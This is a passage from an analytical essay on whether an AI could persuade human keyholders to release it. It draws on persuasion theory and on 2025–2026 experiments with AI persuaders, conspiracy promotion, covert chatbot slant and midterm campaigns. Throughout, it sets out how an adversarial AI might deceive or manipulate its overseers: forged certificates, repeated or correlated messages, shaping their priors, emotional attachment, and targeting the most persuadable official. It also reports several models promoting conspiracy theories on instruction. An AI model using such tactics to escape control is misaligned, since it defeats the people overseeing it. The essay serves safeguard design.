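|---|---|---|
| Persuasion with honest evidence | None | The 0.11% limit holds |
| Persuasion that exploits errors of reasoning | Correct updating | Her belief rises further than the evidence justifies |
| Deception | Understanding how the evidence reached her | Misleading evidence is more common than she thinks |
| Bribery or threats | Unchanged payoffs | She acts at a lower probability |
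| Emotional attachment | Unchanged goals, and often correct updating | She acts at a lower probability and trusts too easily |
| Selection | A sound prior, unchanged goals | Her successor starts from a different prior or acts more readily |

Errors of reasoning can make repetition effective. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) considers the same judge but assumes she changes her beliefs too little or too much in response to evidence. If she changes them only half as much as she should, Kobayashi's formula implies that the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 43% of cases with a single investigation. If she changes them one and a half times as much as she should, the limit is 69%, and the prosecutor can raise it further by splitting his evidence into two rounds.

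Kobayashi also proves that a second round helps a persuader against someone with base-rate neglect, the tendency to give the prior too little weight when new information arrives. One version of the formula replaces the prior odds with their square root at every message. The keyholder's odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 10 after one message, even if it contains no information. Three empty messages take her belief from 1% to 9%, then 24%, then 36%, and more would bring it close to 50%. From there, the adversary needs evidence only nine times as likely when release is warranted as when it isn't. The chance of an unwarranted release is then about 11%, a hundred times the original limit. This is an extreme consequence of the formula, since real people would presumably stop responding to empty messages, but it shows how completely Ville's guarantee depends on correct updating.

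A stubborn keyholder is not reliably safer. *Bayesian Persuasion* assumes a listener who updates fully to the correct posterior. A conservative listener moves only part of the way, so she is harder to persuade in a single round. But *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proves that a persuader who can send any number of messages does better against her by sending several, whereas against a correct reasoner several messages work no better than one.

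Deception does the most damage. Suppose the keyholder believes that release is warranted 1% of the time, that a certain certificate always exists when it is, and that a forged one turns up in one in 1,000 of the other cases. When she sees the certificate, she calculates a posterior of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or 91%, and turns the key. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the adversary can forge the certificate whenever it likes, it can get an unwarranted release every time. Had she known this, she would have ignored the certificate and been safe. To interpret her evidence, she has to know how good the adversary is at forgery, so the calculation depends on the adversary's intelligence even though it seemed not to.

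The listener can also go wrong when every document is genuine. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, she understands each source by itself but wrongly assumes that the sources are independent. With enough sources, a persuader can lead her to any belief he likes with probability approaching 1. In their example, she starts with a 50% belief in the false answer and acts wrongly if that belief reaches two thirds. The persuader can fool her a third of the time with one source, half the time with three, and two thirds of the time with ten. Levy and colleagues present this as a worst case, since the listener notices no connection between the sources.

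The keyholder is even more exposed to this mistake because the adversary always wants to push her in the same direction. A rumour might always circulate when release is warranted and half the time when it is not. Hearing it once should raise her probability that release is warranted from 1% to 2%. If ten analysts repeat it and she treats them as independent witnesses, she doubles her odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024, and ends up at 91%. She would then release in half of the cases where release is not warranted. With 100 analysts, the rumour would convince her at least as strongly even if it circulated in 93% of those cases.

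A poor prior is less dangerous, at least if it is only moderately wrong. A keyholder who starts at 10% without good reason needs evidence 81 times as likely in the warranted case as in the unwarranted one, so her chance of being misled rises from 0.11% to 1.2%. If she starts at 50%, the chance is 11%. An adversary might try to shift her prior years in advance by publishing reassuring work about systems like itself. Ville's inequality still covers these publications if she treats them as messages from an interested party, but if she absorbs them as common knowledge, they become part of her prior.

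The last condition is that the persuader cannot pay the listener or change her payoffs in any other way. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume this, and in his review Kamenica treats incentives as a separate means of influence. A threshold of 90% means that the keyholder regards an unwarranted release as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a warranted release is worth 1 to her and an unwarranted one is worth −9, a bribe worth b on the same scale lowers her threshold to (9 − b) / 10. With b = 4 she acts at 50%, and the chance of an unwarranted release rises to 1%. With b = 8 she acts at 10%, and the chance rises to 9%. With b = 8.9 she turns the key without any evidence.

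Affection for the system could take the place of the money. A keyholder who hates to disappoint the system gets something like b from saying yes, without any payment for an auditor to find.

These conditions often seem to fail in ordinary life. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who commissions research to influence a politician. If the politician updates correctly, the lobbyist in their simple example does best with a study that reveals everything or with no study at all. Yet industry-funded studies often favour the industry more than independent studies do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that the payoffs may differ from those in the example.

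The theorem limits what an adversary can do to an ideal keyholder, but nobody has proved a limit on how far an adversary could push a real keyholder away from the ideal. It therefore does not overturn the third premise of the human substrate argument. It is still useful to designers, because each of its conditions suggests something to protect. For example, major journals consider a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to run many trials and report one. A keyholder could likewise require that any test offered as evidence for release be registered before it is run.

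### Whether real people have a ceiling

How far an adversary could push real people is an empirical question, and opinions differ widely. Some of the disagreement is about what would count as superhuman persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, defines it as persuasion that is meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions. The comparison is with Bill Clinton in a political conversation or Zhou Enlai in a negotiation, rather than with a typical professional. Linch counts lies, misleading selections of true facts, appeals to emotion, and changes in what people expect of one another, as when each general comes to believe that all the others support a coup, but excludes crude threats and crude payments.

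Some sceptics think the communication channel limits how persuasive an AI can be. A chess program far stronger than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, and a superintelligence that can send only 500 words may be in a similar position. On this view, an AI might match the most charismatic leaders in history and tailor its appeal to millions of people at once, but total control of anyone's behaviour is very unlikely. The brain may be too chaotic to predict, and a conversation reveals little of what goes on inside it. They add that much human influence comes from things an isolated program lacks, such as money, status and company. Even Rasputin had the advantage of a frightened family with a sick child, and he was murdered by people he had not charmed.

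This is a good argument against hypnotic control but a weaker one for the keyholder being safe. The prosecutor's best investigation has only two possible results, so a single yes or no per case is enough to reach the theoretical limit. A fire alarm conveys very little information and can still empty a building. A narrow channel removes the persuader's chance to build a friendship, learn what the keyholder fears, and try one approach after another. Those are the ways to break the four conditions, so restricting the channel would help most with a keyholder who had no other reason to trust the message.

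In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Damon Binder (2026) points out that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that was very good at finding actions that benefited both itself and the other person would be very persuasive without any manipulation, so this ability sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be. Binder expects this lower bound to be well above human level.

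Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post had little formal power and had just lost two predecessors their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as potential trades, found out what each senator wanted, and arranged trades that left the participants better off and in his debt. Many senators disliked and distrusted him. An AI could keep track of far more people and offer to solve many of their problems itself. Each person might accept a beneficial deal, even if they regretted how powerful the AI had become, because refusing would do almost nothing to stop others from accepting. Binder allows that competing AIs might limit this, but doubts that competition would stay even.

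A deal changes payoffs, so the keyholder's 0.11% does not protect against one. But Binder's bound assumes a network of people to trade with, which a system on an isolated computer lacks. The problem of the pointless refusal is also milder for a keyholder, who may be able to stop the release alone. It seems more serious for the supervisors, legislators and voters around the keyholder, each of whom has only a small say in the decision.

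Linch argues that AI could become more persuasive than any human without a "cognitive exploit", an input that hijacks a person's thinking as malicious code hijacks a program. It would only have to do what gifted politicians, diplomats and founders of religions already do, but substantially better. This makes the sceptics' case against hypnosis largely irrelevant. One reply is that humans have competed at persuasion throughout their evolution but had no comparable reason to become good at mathematics, so the human peak in persuasion may be much harder to beat than the peak in mathematics. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI fully automates AI research.

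Others think that even a slight advantage would be enough. A likeable system that wasn't especially intelligent might win the loyalty of a few talented people, introduce them to one another, and let them do the difficult work. It could support many such people and focus on those who made progress. Critics reply that rivals copy a successful method and its targets learn to recognise it.

The value of a slight advantage in persuasion depends on whether the adversary can choose its targets. Suppose the advantage raises the chance of winning over each person from 10% to 12%. If any one of 20 people will do, the chance of success rises from 88% to 92%, so the adversary hardly needed the advantage. If the adversary must win over five particular keyholders who decide independently, the chance rises from 0.001% to 0.0025%. A slight advantage is therefore much more alarming in politics or recruitment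 than against a well-designed safeguard that requires several keyholders to agree.

| View | What it predicts as AI improves | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The channel sets a ceiling | Gains from short messages level off, and longer contact adds more than greater intelligence does | Better models keep getting people to break firm commitments after a few hundred words |
| Good deals set a floor | Influence grows with the number of people an AI knows and the favours it can arrange, and people stand by their deals | AI systems with wide access find few offers that people accept |
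| AI can pass the human peak by ordinary means | AI overtakes the best humans in one kind of persuasion after another, using familiar methods | AI stays below the best professionals in real settings while its other abilities keep rising |
| A slight advantage is enough | Systems only a little better than people gather loyal helpers who gain real power | Such systems become common, and rivals and institutions keep them in check |

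The evidence so far does not clearly favour any of these. Linch places the AI systems of mid-2026 between professionals and the best humans in laboratory conversations, but only between ordinary people and professionals in the real world, where their effects have been weak. Industries that depend on persuasion also seem to have taken up AI about as fast as other office work, and much more slowly than software engineering. The sceptics can attribute the gap between laboratory and real-world results to the channel, since a volunteer in an experiment has agreed to sit and read. But the gap may also be temporary, because a sales department needs longer to reorganise around a new tool than a researcher needs to run an experiment.

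## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The evidence for the laboratory half of that gap comes largely from one set of experiments, which compared AI systems with some of the most persuasive people researchers could recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, which means they published their hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting the data. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

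### The contest

In the first three experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Because people may change their answers simply from being asked twice, the researchers counted only the difference from the control group, in percentage points, as persuasion.

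The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders and gave most of them good reasons to try hard. The first group were ordinary online workers. The second were the top tenth of a three-week tournament in which 1,154 such workers competed to change people's minds. The third were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The fourth were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

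| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, and about £8 per conversation | Four days' notice and three hours of tournament practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, the same prizes, and about £8.50 per conversation | Three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research, practice, and their own choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
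| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour and the same prizes | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points in each comparison. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments, because a few exceptional individuals might have matched the AI without raising their group's average. The most persuasive person moved people by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same analysis. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which could hide a real outlier. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

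### Why the AI won

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI with a tool that let them talk to it and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

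The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, it tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by giving more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. The volunteers barely noticed the false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no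 correlation (0.05) with the volunteers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't show why. Each extra claim might persuade a little, a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular reader, or a long list might just look like a strong case. Volume doesn't fully explain the tie either. A rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so skilled people may get more out of each claim.

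The effect of information may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that instructions to argue with facts and evidence made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 much less persuasive.

The tie is probably the study's most useful result for someone designing a safeguard. Limiting a keyholder to a few short messages from a system removes the advantage that these models had over people. But the slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and a length limit wouldn't stop a convincing forgery in a short message.

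### Donations and decay

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children competed against an AI to raise more for it. After each conversation, the volunteer could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations, and calls the experimental set-ups contrived. The objection seems fair, although the canvassers faced the same artificial task and had far more relevant experience.

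Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again for a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who rated their attitudes five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants a new £1 bonus and found no detectable effect of the earlier persuasion on how much they donated.

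The decay matters a great deal for elections, where weeks may pass between a conversation and a vote. It is much less reassuring about a keyholder, who only has to stay persuaded until she turns the key. A compulsory waiting period would help if the effect faded quickly, but the available measurements are too far apart to show how long the wait should be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. It is also unclear whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and a system that a keyholder supervises every day would have many chances to persuade her again.

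### When the conclusion is false

Most policy questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, but whether an AI system is safe to release usually has a right answer, so it would help keyholders if true conclusions were easier to argue for than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

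In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which they had removed the safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when it argued for the conspiracy theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version, with safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and said they had learned more, when it argued for the theory.

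Those instructions permitted the AI to invent evidence. In a third experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief then rose by 4.6 points when the AI promoted a theory, about a third of the earlier rise, and still fell by about 11 points when it argued against one. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI did not really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. It was also less persuasive when it did try.

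Some of the effect remained because the AI could mislead people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor couldn't do this, since the law made him report everything he found. A keyholder may therefore reach the wrong conclusion even after checking that every statement in a report is correct.

In the earlier policy experiments, by contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The two results are compatible. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, and someone arguing that the moon landing was faked needs lies much more than an advocate for an ordinary policy, who has plenty of true things to say.

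A truthfulness rule protects people only if the system follows it. Of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories as instructed and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly declined, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Its refusals show that developers can build such a restraint into a capable model, but this is little help against an adversary, which by definition is a system whose restraints have failed or never existed.

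Correction may be more useful because it works from outside the system. In the first two experiments, a second AI rebutted the false claims immediately after the conversation, and belief fell below its starting level. But the second AI had the whole transcript and the instructions given to the first, and the researchers had already told participants that they had probably heard false claims. A colleague giving a keyholder a second opinion would rarely have that much information.

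### From attitudes to actions

A change of mind does not always lead to action. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points, which was not significant, when the AI argued for it. Private beliefs had moved about as far in both cases. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public, perhaps because being wrong in public is embarrassing. This is encouraging for safeguards that make a keyholder explain her decision to others.

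In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured real actions among 14,779 people in Britain. An AI tried to get people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs, by entering their name and email address on a website. Compared with a control group, the conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

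The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not tend to get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Instructions to give people facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures, which they increased by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine every technique increased signatures most, by 23.7 points. The techniques included getting people to plan when and how they would act, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones.

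The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to detect. The poor performance of factual arguments is stronger evidence, because it reversed their usual advantage.

The changes in attitude also came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. If keyholders are similar, the person most at risk might be one who already half agrees with the system but has never acted on it. A test that measured only changes in attitude could miss that risk, since her attitude would have little room to change.

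### What an average says about one keyholder

None of these experiments tested whether people could be persuaded to break a rule. A volunteer who changes her mind about a tax loses nothing, whereas a keyholder who releases an AI system without authorisation may lose her job and endanger other people. The keyholder has also been warned that someone might try to persuade her. Her chance of giving in after a 14-minute conversation is probably much lower than the 13% that a 13-point shift in policy attitudes might suggest.

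An adversary might also have advantages that these experiments left out. The persuaders were strangers with one short conversation, while a deployed system might have months and might pass itself off as a trusted colleague. It could also learn a great deal about its target, though the evidence so far suggests that this advantage is small. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the AI personal information added less than half a point on average. But that information consisted of demographic details, political views and stated reasons for opinions, and did not include debts or private fears.

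Even a realistic experiment that reported only an average would not show how far the most persuadable person would move. Suppose a keyholder's willingness to turn the key starts at 5 on a 0–100 scale, and she will act if it reaches 90, a shift of 85 points. If the average shift is 14, everyone may have moved by 14 points, and no such keyholder would act. But one person in six may instead have moved by 85 points while the other five did not move at all, since 85 / 6 is about 14. One keyholder in six would then turn the key.

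People's responses varied widely in the conspiracy experiments. In the first, belief rose by 13.6 points on average, but 7% of participants moved by at least 40 points towards the theory. In the second, a single conversation took one participant from 49% to 99% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After the correction, that participant's confidence was 10%. Some of these swings may come from people using the scale carelessly, and the experiments had no control group that could show how many.

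Costello and colleagues also tried to predict who was most persuadable. They measured this as the gap between a person's expected belief after hearing the case for a theory and after hearing the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further, while frequent users of AI and people with more education moved somewhat less. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. An organisation might use such findings when choosing keyholders, but they describe tendencies in large groups and would be a poor guide to one applicant.

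This variation helps an adversary that needs to persuade only one person out of several, as when a single refusal blocks the two-key off switch. It helps even more if the adversary can work out in advance which official is easiest to persuade.

Researchers could measure failures directly, by counting how many people break a rule when an AI tries to make them. If all n participants resist, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The ideal reasoner's chance of an unwarranted release was at most 0.11%. Showing with 95% confidence that real keyholders are as reliable would take about 2,700 participants without a single failure, which is feasible, since the expert study had more than twice as many. But the result would apply only to people like the participants, facing the same AI, and a particular keyholder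 could still be more persuadable than any of them.

### Why later models may do better

Earlier measurements of AI persuasion have been poor guides to its limits. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 written messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the researchers predicted that further increases in size would not help much. That prediction may well have been right for single messages, but it did not set a limit on AI persuasion overall. The following year, many of the same researchers found that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

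AI also outperformed political advertising in one comparison. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. When Chen and colleagues tested newer models in a similar setting in August 2025, conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Later models were also more persuasive in the conspiracy experiments, with a rise of 11.9 points for the standard GPT-4o and 16 to 23 points for the three later models that complied. But these later models wrote about twice as much and talked to a younger group of people, so better reasoning may not explain the difference.

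*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and its success at persuasion. Other evidence suggests that adding computing power alone increases persuasiveness slowly. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training available to them would move people by 15.9 points, and that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling the 15.9-point effect would take about ten billion times as much computing power.

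But later stages of training can make a model much more persuasive without making it larger. Two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also built a system to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A model's measured persuasiveness may therefore not even be an upper limit for that same model once someone has adapted it for persuasion.

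Experiments may also underestimate how persuasive models are, because researchers have to follow ethical rules. Linch compares two measurements of GPT-4o on arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's own test, raters placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the live forum, the model reached the 98th percentile. Some of those accounts invented personal histories, such as being a rape victim. The two tests measured different things, so the gap is only suggestive, but an adversary would presumably feel free to lie in this way.

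There are reasons to expect AI's persuasiveness to stop growing at some point. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, and that few people outside a paid experiment may be willing to sit through long, fact-filled arguments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects found in studies have not appeared in the wider world at all. A psychological limit would be very useful to someone designing a safeguard, but only if it applied to the most persuadable keyholder and someone knew where it was.

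## An eight-week field experiment and the 2026 US midterms

The participants in all these experiments had a persuasive conversation because researchers paid them to. In everyday life, people decide what to ask a chatbot, and they seldom ask about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how persuasive a chatbot is when it has to wait for a suitable moment. They preregistered the experiment and ran it in the summer before the US midterm elections.

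### Covert argument in everyday use

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They had built a platform much like commercial chatbots, with web search, voice conversations and a choice of two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants simply got used to the platform by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip.

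In August 2026, Velez and colleagues randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and AI.

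The researchers instructed the covert chatbot to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Another model checked these remarks, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

Openings were rare. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to every group's home screen, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. It did not always argue the side it was supposed to, and over the eight weeks the average participant had only 1.2 conversations in which it did, each with a short argument.

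| Group | People | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in a yes-or-no vote (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert argument for eight weeks | 1,422 | 0.034 | 1 |
| Unmodified chatbot, then one overt conversation | 632 | 0.36 | 21 |
| Unmodified chatbot only | 1,106 | Comparison group | Comparison group |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, and a shift of 0.034 moves them to about the 51st. For the last column, the researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes vote and every other answer as a no.

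The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and the interval for the one-point shift in votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

### Why the effect was so small

Velez and colleagues explain the result with an old distinction in political science between receiving a message and accepting it, both of which are necessary to change someone's mind. Paid experiments guarantee that everyone receives the message, but the covert chatbot had difficulty both reaching people and getting them to accept what it said.

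Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much each difficulty mattered. The covert instruction raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations per person reached, so low exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap.

Time may account for another factor of two. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had heard their last argument weeks before. Among those who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14, though this figure is uncertain because people who discussed money the day before may differ from the rest. The remaining factor of about 2.6 (0.36 / 0.14) would then reflect the weakness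 of a passing remark. The sentences naming basic income had a median total of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

The overt conversation's advantage might also have shrunk with time. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted until an election.

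Velez and colleagues also tested whether the effect was larger among people whose earlier conversations offered more openings. It was not, although the third with the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78. This is weak evidence that repetition does nothing, because the groups differed by only about one conversation. If each conversation shifted people by about 0.03 standard deviations, the comparison would be too imprecise to detect the difference.

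Some participants noticed the slant. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and more intent on persuading them (by about 0.13, compared with 1.55 for the overt chatbot). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company could not make the slant much stronger without driving users away. That seems plausible, though the covert group trusted the platform as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages.

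The study's design probably made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be, because participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week and the researchers steered them towards economics. On a polarised issue the effect would presumably be smaller still. But a determined company could train a model to persuade, slant its answers across many subjects, or raise the topic more often. The participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive information. They were also an unusual group, since fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled.

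### Texts and advertisements in the midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms also struggled to get people to listen. Text messages were the closest thing to the conversations that work so well in experiments. Usually a person writes the opening message, and an AI takes over if the voter replies. Supporters of both parties tried this method. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who adopted it despite being "personally pretty against AI".

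About one message in a hundred led to a conversation. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million people, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% responded. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner in a texting firm puts the response rate at 5–10%, but also says that 2.5 million messages produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Both figures may be right if people received several messages each, or if many replied only to ask the firm to stop.

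Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1% reply. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as the overt one about basic income, the campaign would gain about 2,100 supporters. But the same texting firm says that only 10–20% of respondents exchange ten or more messages. If only these longer conversations win supporters, the gain falls to between 210 and 420. That could decide a very close local race but would be unlikely to decide a national one. Texting itself may be part of the reason, since even ordinary political texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

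Campaigns spent far more on advertising. Tadepalli estimates that at least $187 million went to AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it from Republicans, who lost badly. The spending mainly shows that campaigns wanted cheaper video. The result is a poor test of AI's persuasive ability, because viewers cannot question an advertisement or hear an answer to their own objections.

### Reading persuasion from the polls

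Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the national results. He argues that if AI messages were changing minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans, who used them most. Polls would have missed part of that swing, so Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

But many other things affect polling errors. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. Morris mostly blames pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, attributes about half of the error in the national vote to an unexpectedly large swing among young people. Before the election, Dimock (2026),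 in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warned about fake respondents and surveys in which AI invents the answers. Errors of this size could easily have hidden a Republican advantage of a point or so.

Advertisements that changed minds in September would already have affected the October polls, so they would leave no gap between the polls and the result. Also, nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a party may spend more because it expects to lose.

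A better test is whether individual voters changed sides late in the campaign. In Morris's final poll, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who said they would definitely vote were backing Democrats for the House. Among Trump's 2024 voters who actually voted, 7% backed Democrats. For Harris's voters, the poll matched the result exactly. Late Republican persuasion would produce a drop like the one among Trump voters, but two points is within the margin of error. These figures make a large late conversion unlikely, which supports Tadepalli's conclusion better than the overall miss does.

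A small effect would still be undetectable. The next table shows how much total support would shift if a given share of voters each had one conversation pushing them in the same direction and the 21-point effect lasted until they voted. Both assumptions err on the side of a larger shift.

| Share of voters who have the conversation | Change in total support (pp) |
|---|---|
| 1%, about the response rate to AI texts | 0.2 |
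| 8% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 10.5 |
| 100% | 21 |

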